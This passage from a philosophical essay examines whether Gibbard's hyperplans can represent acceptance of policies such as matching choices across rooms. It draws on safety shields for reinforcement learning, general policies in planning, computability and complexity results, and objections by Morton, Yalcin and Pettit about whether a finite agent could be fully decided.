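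That reply doesn't resolve the case of the two rooms, where the matching and mixed policies lead to different outcomes. But a decision theorist could object to the aim itself. If the matching policies are better than the mixed ones, then Left is the better act in A if the agent would turn left in B, and Right is better if she would turn right there. What she should do in A therefore depends on what she would do in a room she will never see, which standard expected utility theory doesn't allow. I think the official's case shows that the aim can still be reasonable, because an applicant who is refused can fairly complain that the other applicant would have been approved.

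### What the history leaves out

A defender of hyperplans could reply that each occasion includes a world with its entire past, not just the rooms. This reply works for another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which an agent must always move in the same direction on a grid. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward can make the four acceptable policies, and no others, best. But a hyperplan can permit every direction on the first move and, after that, only the direction of the previous move.

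In the two rooms, the agent has no previous turn to repeat. When she arrives in room A, her history includes the result of the coin toss but nothing about room B, because she hasn't been there. So even a hyperplan that responds to her whole history must permit both turns in each room if it is to allow both matching policies.

If she chose a policy before the coin landed, her decision is part of the history. The hyperplan can then permit her to adopt either matching policy, forbid the mixed ones, and require her to do as she decided. This is similar to making a die roll into an act. It would suit an official who adopts a rule each morning, but it doesn't help with an agent who arrives in the room without having thought about it.

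If a possible world also settles what she would do in the other room, a hyperplan could require Left in room A in every world where she would turn left in B. This formally separates the policies, but Gibbard requires a plan to permit the same acts on occasions the agent can't tell apart, so she would have to know what she would do in B. She would also have to treat half of her policy as a settled fact while deciding the other half. An agent who was about to turn right in B would learn only that she must turn right in A, even if "left in both" would have been just as acceptable.

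The same structure creates a problem for shields when some risk is tolerable. Suppose each room has a safe act and a risky one that always causes a crash, and we accept any policy that crashes with a probability of at most 0.5. Taking the risk in one room is acceptable, but taking it in both makes a crash certain. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use an example like this to prove that no shield can block every unsafe policy and allow every safe one. To allow the policies that take the risk in only one room, a shield must permit it in both rooms, so it also allows the policy that takes both risks. The problem disappears when the acceptable risk is zero, and the ordinary rule for safety aims then works.

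Their shields can use the full history, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier acts. Their proof shows that even such a shield, if it allows two policies, must also allow any policy whose every possible history could have come from one of the two. They explain that limits on probability concern the whole tree of possible events, while a shield observes only one path through it.

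A shield therefore has to assume something about the other branches. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes the worst about them, so it is safe but blocks the risky act in both rooms. Their optimistic shield assumes the best and permits the act in both, which isn't safe. Between these are what they call saturated shields, which are safe but couldn't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. One permits the risk only in room A, and another only in room B. Others divide the risk between the rooms, for example by allowing the act with probability up to 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B. As with the coffee stops, there is usually more than one way to permit as much as possible.

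They also built shields that get closer to a saturated one as data accumulates. In a slippery corridor with a pit, where the agent was allowed a 10% risk, a traditional shield permitted only 2% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety. The new shields permitted about 20% and kept the risk at 10%.

The equivalent for the matching policies would be to choose one of them. A hyperplan that requires turning left in both rooms excludes the mixed policies, but it also forbids turning right in both, which was supposed to be acceptable.

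### Accepting either policy without being undecided

A *set* of two hyperplans can express the pattern. One requires Left in both rooms and the other requires Right in both, so the set corresponds exactly to the two acceptable policies.

But such a set already represents indecision. This one represents an official who thinks that exactly one of the two matching policies is right and hasn't worked out which. If we also used it for an official who thinks that either policy is fine, we couldn't distinguish indifference from indecision.

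We could restore the difference by letting a fully decided planner accept a set of whole policies, instead of a set of acts on each occasion. For the two rooms, there would then be 15 complete views instead of nine, and an undecided person would leave more than one open. The official who accepts either matching policy would leave open only the view containing both. The official who can't tell which matching policy is right would leave open two views, each containing one of them.

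The logic would work much as before, since it requires only complete views that opinions can rule out. The change would fit less well with Gibbard's account, on which permitting an act means keeping it among the acts one might pick. An official with one application on her desk can pick only whether to grant it. To accept both matching policies, she would also need an attitude towards how she would have treated the other applicant, and nothing she picks today can show that attitude.

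## Could a finite agent be decided about everything?

Few officials have a view about every application they will never see, and a hyperplan covers every application that anyone could ever receive. Gibbard calls a planner who has settled all of this "hyperdecided". Could a person or a machine with limited memory and time be hyperdecided? The answer depends on what it takes to have settled something, and there are at least four possibilities:

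- The agent has stored a verdict for every act on every occasion.
- She has a rule that fixes every verdict, even if she has never applied it.
- She can work out every verdict in a finite time.
- She accepts every verdict as her own view about what to do.

Being able to work out an answer from a rule is different from storing the answer or having an opinion about it. A pocket calculator has a rule for adding and can work out billions of sums, but it stores hardly any of them and has no opinion about the answers.

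### A table of verdicts

Suppose the courier's occasions differ only in 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether the parcel is fragile, and that she always has the same three acts. There are then 2³⁰ occasions, a little over a billion. Each has seven possible permitted sets, so recording one takes log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. The whole table takes about 377 megabytes, which would fit on a cheap phone. A table that named a single act for each occasion would take about 213 megabytes.

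Each further feature doubles the table. With 40 features, it takes about 386 gigabytes. A black-and-white picture only 20 dots wide and 15 dots high has 300 features, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ occasions, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Gibbard requires a plan to treat alike any occasions the agent can't tell apart. A finite agent can distinguish only finitely many occasions, so her plan needs only finitely many verdicts, but that is still more than she can store separately. If the courier's memory and senses together hold 300 bits, she can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different conditions, and a table with a separate verdict for each would need vastly more than 300 bits. In general, an agent with *n* bits can be in 2ⁿ conditions, so no finite agent can store a separate verdict for each of its own possible states of mind, let alone for everyone else's.

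### Rules for infinitely many problems

A rule can be much shorter than the table it replaces. For example, "Permit either road at a fork, and require delivery at a house" covers every possible fork and house.

Researchers in automated planning look for rules of this kind, which they call general policies. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, give an example with towers of blocks and a robot gripper that holds one block at a time. The robot has to clear everything off a particular block, A. Two rules are enough, however many blocks there are:

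1. If the gripper is empty and there are blocks above A, pick up a block so that the number above A falls.
2. If the gripper is holding a block, put it down without changing the number above A.

Each round takes one block off A's tower, so the robot must eventually finish. If the second rule let the number of blocks above A change, the robot could keep picking up a block and putting it back above A without ever finishing, like the courier who always waits.

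These rules are closer to a hyperplan than to an ordinary policy, because they let the robot put a block on the table or on any tower that doesn't contain A, without choosing between them. Bonet and Geffner define a policy as a set of permitted transitions between states, and it solves a problem only if every course of events it permits ends at the goal. They also require it to permit something in every state the robot can reach before it finishes, provided the goal is still possible, which resembles Gibbard's ban on empty sets. But once A is clear and the gripper is empty, neither of the robot's rules applies, whereas a hyperplan would still have to permit something, even if only standing still.

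The method learns such rules from example plans and can handle millions of states and hundreds of thousands of candidate features. People can read the rules and check that they are correct. A neural network is much harder to check, but it is also finite and gives an output for every input it can receive, including inputs unlike any in its training.

A network may still be unable to produce the right outputs. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, explain that common network designs can use only features definable in a logic with two variables and counting. Such a network can learn to guide an agent around obstacles to a given cell of a grid if the description treats each cell as one object, but not if it gives each position as a pair of coordinates. (Their remedy is a network that represents pairs of objects as well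 as single ones.) So whether an agent can have a good rule for a set of problems may depend on how it describes them.

Most hyperplans have no short rule. Of all the possible tables for the courier with 30 features, fewer than one in a thousand have a description more than ten bits shorter than the table, because there are far fewer descriptions that short than there are tables.

When there are infinitely many occasions, most hyperplans have no finite rule. Suppose the courier can wait at the fork any number of times, and consider only whether a hyperplan permits waiting on each visit. A program is a finite string of symbols, so we can imagine a numbered list of all the programs that answer this question for every visit. Take the hyperplan that permits waiting on visit *n* exactly when program *n* forbids it. It differs from every program on the list on at least one visit, so no program computes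 it. In set-theoretic terms, there are uncountably many hyperplans but only countably many programs.

This matters less than it seems, because most of these hyperplans follow no pattern that anyone could state, and nobody would have a reason to hold them. But some plans that no program can carry out are easy to state.

### Verdicts that nobody can work out

Suppose a bookmaker hands the courier the text of a computer program and invites her to bet on whether it will ever stop once started. The rule "Bet on stopping if it will stop, and against stopping if it won't" settles which bet to make for every program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure gives the right answer for every program, so she can't always follow this rule.

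The courier has the whole program in front of her but can't work out what follows from it, whereas an investor who plans to buy low and sell high can't see whether the price is low. Gibbard's requirement about occasions the agent can't tell apart doesn't exclude her rule, because she can tell two programs apart by their text. A model built from possible worlds can't represent her doubt in the usual way, since a program that never stops doesn't stop in any possible world. Yalcin mentions this idealisation, known as the problem of logical omniscience, and suggests that dividing an agent's mind into several parts might reduce it.

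For ordinary decision processes there is better news. If there are finitely many states and the agent can see which one she is in, standard methods find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this is nevertheless among the hardest problems of its class, so spreading the work over many processors most likely won't speed it up much. (It does if every act has a certain result, as the courier's acts do.)

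However, "the size of the problem" here includes the number of states, and 300 features produce far too many states to list. The natural way to describe such a problem is to list the features and how each act changes them. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, when the description is compact enough, no method can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the description's length.

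What the agent can observe also matters. These results are for processes that run for a limited number of steps:

| What the agent observes | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| The whole state | Polynomial time |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but there is most likely no quick way to find one in every case. A quick method is even less likely to exist for PSPACE-complete problems. Planning for an agent who sees nothing is easier than planning for one who sees a little, because an agent who sees nothing needs only one sequence of acts. An agent who can hear 20 yes-or-no answers needs instructions for about a million possible series of answers.

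*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* suggests that considering only small policies, those with short descriptions, saves some effort. Finding the best small policy is probably easier than finding the best policy of any size, but it is still at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard.

When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can determine, for every partially observed problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. No algorithm can always determine whether some policy yields more than a given amount either, even with discounting. With discounting, the agent can approximate the best value as closely as she likes, because rewards far enough in the future hardly count, but she may still be unable to tell whether that value is exactly 5 or slightly more.

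### Ties that nobody can recognise

The same difference between approximating a number and knowing it exactly makes ties hard to detect. A real number is computable if some program can approximate it to any accuracy we ask for. Suppose the courier has one such program for the value of Left and another for the value of Right. If the values differ, she will find out by calculating both more accurately until their margins of error no longer overlap. If they are equal, the approximations will keep agreeing, and she will never know whether a more accurate calculation would reveal a difference.

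No cleverer method always works. Suppose house B pays a tip *x* on top of the usual reward of 10. The tip depends on a computer program. If the program stops at step *n*, the tip is 2⁻ⁿ, and if the program never stops, the tip is 0. This tip is a computable number. To find it to within 2⁻ᵏ, we run the program for *k* steps and answer 0 if it hasn't stopped by then. The two roads have these values:

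Left = 9

Right = 0.9 × (10 + x) = 9 + 0.9x

They tie exactly when the program never stops. A courier who could always recognise a tie could therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

She can still go right, which is at least as good as going left whether or not the program stops. More generally, if she calculates the value of each road to within 0.01 and takes the road with the higher result, she never loses more than 0.02, and she can make the possible loss as small as she likes by calculating more accurately. So she can compute a policy that is very nearly optimal, but not the hyperplan that permits exactly the best acts. Engineers can usually ignore this, because failing to notice a tie doesn't make their choice any worse. It matters for Gibbard's purposes because whether there is a tie determines whether the hyperplan permits Left or forbids it.

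Suppose she instead decides to permit any act within 0.1 of the best. The difficulty then moves to acts that fall short by exactly 0.1. If she uses calculated shortfalls that are accurate to within 0.02, she will permit every act whose true shortfall is at most 0.08 and forbid every act whose true shortfall is above 0.12. In between, the verdict depends on the rounding, and two programs that accurately approximate the same number can lead her to different verdicts.

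No program can draw such a line using only the size of the shortfall. It has to answer after reading the shortfall to some finite accuracy, so it must give the same verdict for every shortfall close enough to the actual one. The verdict therefore can't change at any point as the shortfall increases gradually from 0 to 10.

Some views about what to do avoid this difficulty. If the rewards, probabilities and discount factor are all fractions, the optimal values of a finite, fully observed problem are fractions too, and the courier can compare them exactly. A courier who thinks both roads are okay for a reason unrelated to the roads' values doesn't have to check for a tie. So how hard it is to be hyperdecided depends partly on one's view about what to do.

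### When an output is a decision

Suppose the courier's rule is to deliver at every house, and she comes to a house that is on fire. The rule gives Deliver. It would be odd to say that she had already decided to deliver parcels to burning houses. She would probably say that she hadn't considered the possibility of a fire.

An agent hasn't decided a question just because there is a fact about what she would do. If the laws of physics determine what the courier would do on every occasion she could face, then there is a function from her occasions to her acts. It gives an output even for questions that she finds agonising and hasn't decided. Some of its outputs are acts she would perform by mistake, out of habit or on a whim, and it doesn't specify which other acts she would have thought permissible.

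If every decision required a separate conscious thought, people would have decided hardly anything. Most people have never considered whether to push a neighbour off a ferry. Yet they aren't undecided about it, because if somebody asked, they would answer at once without feeling that they were making up their minds.

A reasonable test lies between these. We could say that an agent accepts a verdict if it follows from what she already thinks and she would endorse it without further deliberation. A finite agent can then accept infinitely many verdicts by accepting one general rule. She is undecided wherever she would stop to think, even if her rule gives a verdict there. To be hyperdecided, she would need a rule she would not stop to question in any possible circumstance. A fanatic might have such a rule, but it isn't obvious that an agent should want one.

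The courier can also accept a rule and still doubt some of its verdicts. She may be confident that she should always deliver, and equally confident that she would reject at least one of the rule's endless applications if she saw it. These opinions strictly conflict, but it would be rash of her to give up the doubt just to make them consistent.

To apply Gibbard's account of permission to a machine, we can look for a stage before it picks an act when some acts are still candidates and others aren't. The robot with two rules has such a stage, because the rules leave it several places to put a block. A network that goes straight from input to a single act may have no such stage, so it could have an output for every occasion without having permitted or forbidden anything.

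### Plans with gaps

Bratman's planners adopt partial plans, such as delivering a parcel on Thursday, and fill in the details later. Once they have the plan, they next need to work out how to get to the address. They can also dismiss options that clash with the plan, such as spending Thursday at the beach, without weighing everything up again. For these purposes, a plan must be firm about some things but needn't cover everything.

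An agent needs gaps in her plan only because thinking takes time and effort. If it took neither, she could decide now to go left unless there is a queue, and lose nothing compared with deciding later. Suppose the courier loses 0.1 by thinking in advance about a possible road closure, and 0.9 by waiting at the fork to think about it when it happens. Planning ahead is then worthwhile only for closures with a probability above 1/9. If there are a hundred possible closures, she would lose 10 by planning for all of them, which is more than the delivery is worth to her.

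The statistician Leonard Savage had a similar worry about decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted the proverb "Look before you leap" with the one about crossing bridges when you come to them. Taken to the extreme, the first would mean choosing a single policy for your entire life, in every detail, before doing anything else. Savage thought this ridiculous, and observed that people can't even plan a picnic that way. In practice they use what he called small worlds, simplified decision problems that ignore most of the differences between possible states of the world.

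The courier's fork and two houses make up a small world. Outcomes in a small world usually hide further choices. If we describe only the fork and treat "arriving at house A" as an outcome worth 10, we assume that she will deliver the parcel when she gets there. In a slightly larger world, delivering is a choice, and the outcome is being paid. In a still larger one, she has to decide what to do with the money. Savage admitted that he couldn't give general principles for selecting a good small world and thought it might be a matter of judgment and experience. A hyperplan covers the largest world there is, so it doesn't require this selection, but it is also too large for anyone to write down.

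Computers also often leave decisions until they need to make them. A chess program searches ahead from the position on the board rather than storing a move for every position. We can still talk about its policy, meaning the move it would choose in each position, although that move may depend on how long it has to search.

Planning at the moment of choice avoids the giant table, but not always the hard computation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis considered agents in partially observed problems who may prepare for as long as they like but must then compute each act quickly, with limited memory. They showed that, most likely, no such agent can carry out an optimal policy in every problem. Unlimited preparation doesn't help enough, because the agent can't store all the results.

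### The principle of commitment

If no finite agent could be hyperdecided, this may be a problem for Gibbard's theory. By his principle of commitment, ordinary people are committed to whatever they would accept in every hyperdecided state they could reach without changing their minds.

Gibbard needs this principle both for the logic of everyday arguments and for his argument in *Thinking How to Live* that everyone is committed to there being some factual property that all and only okay acts share. A fully decided planner has a verdict on every possible act, so she could in principle describe each okay act in purely factual terms and join the descriptions with "or". The result would be an enormous description that fits all the okay acts and nothing else. The description would differ between hyperplans, but every hyperplan would have one. Ordinary people are therefore committed to there being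 such a property, even if they have no idea what it is.

Morton objects that the principle is either false or too weak to support this argument, depending on which complete states we count. Suppose we count only states that a functioning agent could be in. An agent with an opinion on everything would notice that she had one, so in each of these states she would believe that her opinions were complete. The principle then implies that you are committed to thinking that your own opinions are complete, which is absurd.

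Now suppose we count every consistent and complete list of opinions that adds to yours. One such list might include "waiting is okay on visit 1", "waiting is okay on visit 2" and so on for every visit, together with "there is a visit on which waiting isn't okay". No finite selection from this list is contradictory, so it may count as consistent under the rules of a formal system. Another list might give every okay act a suitable factual property, yet include the claim that some okay act lacks it. Gibbard's conclusion is then missing from some of the complete lists, so we can't use the principle to derive it.

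This second objection works against lists of sentences but not against hyperplans understood as functions. A function either forbids waiting on some visit or permits it on all of them, so none corresponds to the strange list. We can also explain commitment without supposing that anybody could be hyperdecided, just as we can use a truth table without imagining a person whose beliefs are given by one of its rows. If a claim holds for every world-and-hyperplan pair that a person leaves open, rejecting it would leave her with no open pairs, and that is enough to make rejecting it incoherent.

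Yalcin can say this more easily than Gibbard, who treats a hyperplan as a state of mind. In his 2022 replies, Gibbard plays down this difference. He says that a way things might be and the belief that things are that way correspond closely, and that he goes back and forth between them, though he admits that this needs far more analysis. He also discusses Stalnaker's objection about the sentence "Although I don't believe that grass is green, it is". The sentence describes a possible situation, but to represent it by a state of mind, Gibbard needs someone who believes that grass is green and believes that she doesn't believe it. He accepts that his approach requires such states, which are the same peculiar combinations that Morton complained about, but he doesn't think this rules the approach out.

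Gibbard's account of truth also has a version that doesn't need a hyperdecided thinker. In this version, we ask whether a claim fits the maximally specific way things are, rather than whether such a thinker would agree with it. For claims about what to do, this includes a maximally specific way to live, which could exist even if no mind could contain it.

### Plans that depend on our limits

Morton also objects that many of our plans are reactions to our limitations. The courier writes down addresses because she forgets them, and sets off early because she gets lost. She would make very different plans if she had a better memory and sense of direction. Morton therefore doubts that what we would decide without our limitations is much of a guide to what we should do given that we have them.

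But a hyperplan also covers cases other than the unlimited planner's own, including being a forgetful courier with all her characteristics. Gibbard's example is a person determined to stay in bed. Gibbard can require himself to get up if he is in that person's situation, even though the situation includes the determination to stay in bed. Likewise, a planner with a perfect memory can require herself to take notes if she has a bad one.

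This answers Morton about memory, but limited reasoning is harder to deal with. Suppose only a very long calculation would reveal which road is better. A hyperplan can require the better road, because the result of the calculation is the same in every possible world. That instruction is useless to a courier who can't finish the calculation. We would have to extend Gibbard's requirement so that a plan treats alike any occasions she can't tell apart by reasoning she can do in time. We would also have to count thinking for another minute as one of her acts. A plan could then require her to stop calculating and pick a road. Computer scientists have a related standard called bounded optimality, which compares a program only with other programs that could run on the same machine.

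The philosopher Philip Pettit reads the fully decided state as an ideal limit, which nobody has to reach as long as people can move towards it by settling one question after another. This idea is attractive because somebody may be able to settle what is permitted on any given occasion, even if nobody could settle it for every occasion. The limit would still be an odd state of mind. At every stage on the way, the courier correctly believes that she hasn't settled everything. If the limit consists of the opinions she reaches and never gives up, it includes this belief, which would be false at the limit. The idea works better if we leave out her opinions about her own opinions.

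A larger mind would still face the difficulty Yalcin raised about Holmes and the missed train, because no mind could coherently believe the information in question. If Yalcin is right, even a god who had decided everything would not be a complete model of thinking about what to do.

### Standards for agents who fall short

Reinforcement learning also relies on complete plans that nobody can compute. A partially observed problem with a million states has an optimal policy, and a learner can be close to it or far from it even if nobody knows what it is. Chess is a familiar example of the same thing. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with seven or fewer pieces, and players use the results to find mistakes in their endgames. A move in a position with more pieces can be just as much of a mistake, even if nobody can yet prove it.

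We can often put a limit on how far an agent falls short of the best policy without finding that policy. The courier with the smudged label gets a return of 6.48 if she asks a passer-by once and follows the answer. She can't do better than a courier who already knows the right house, who gets 9. So asking once is within 2.52 of the best she can do.

Once the rewards are fixed, there is a highest possible return, and a courier who earns less has fallen short of it. No similar standard measures how far an ordinary person is from being hyperdecided. Yalcin points out that although there is an actual world for our factual beliefs to match, there is no "actual hyperplan" for our plans to match. On this view, a courier who leaves nine hyperplans open is no further from the truth than one who leaves only one open. A courier has made a logical mistake only if her opinions leave no hyperplan open.

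Finite agents can't always tell whether they meet even this modest standard. Suppose the courier has a few hundred opinions that combine verdicts with "and", "or" and "not", such as "either waiting is forbidden at the fork or dumping is okay at house B". To check whether any hyperplan fits all of them, she has to solve a version of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. She may therefore be committed to a conclusion she will never reach, or hold inconsistent opinions with no practical way of finding the conflict. We might not blame her for missing the conflict, but her opinions would still be inconsistent, just as a chess move can lose the game even if no human player could have seen why.
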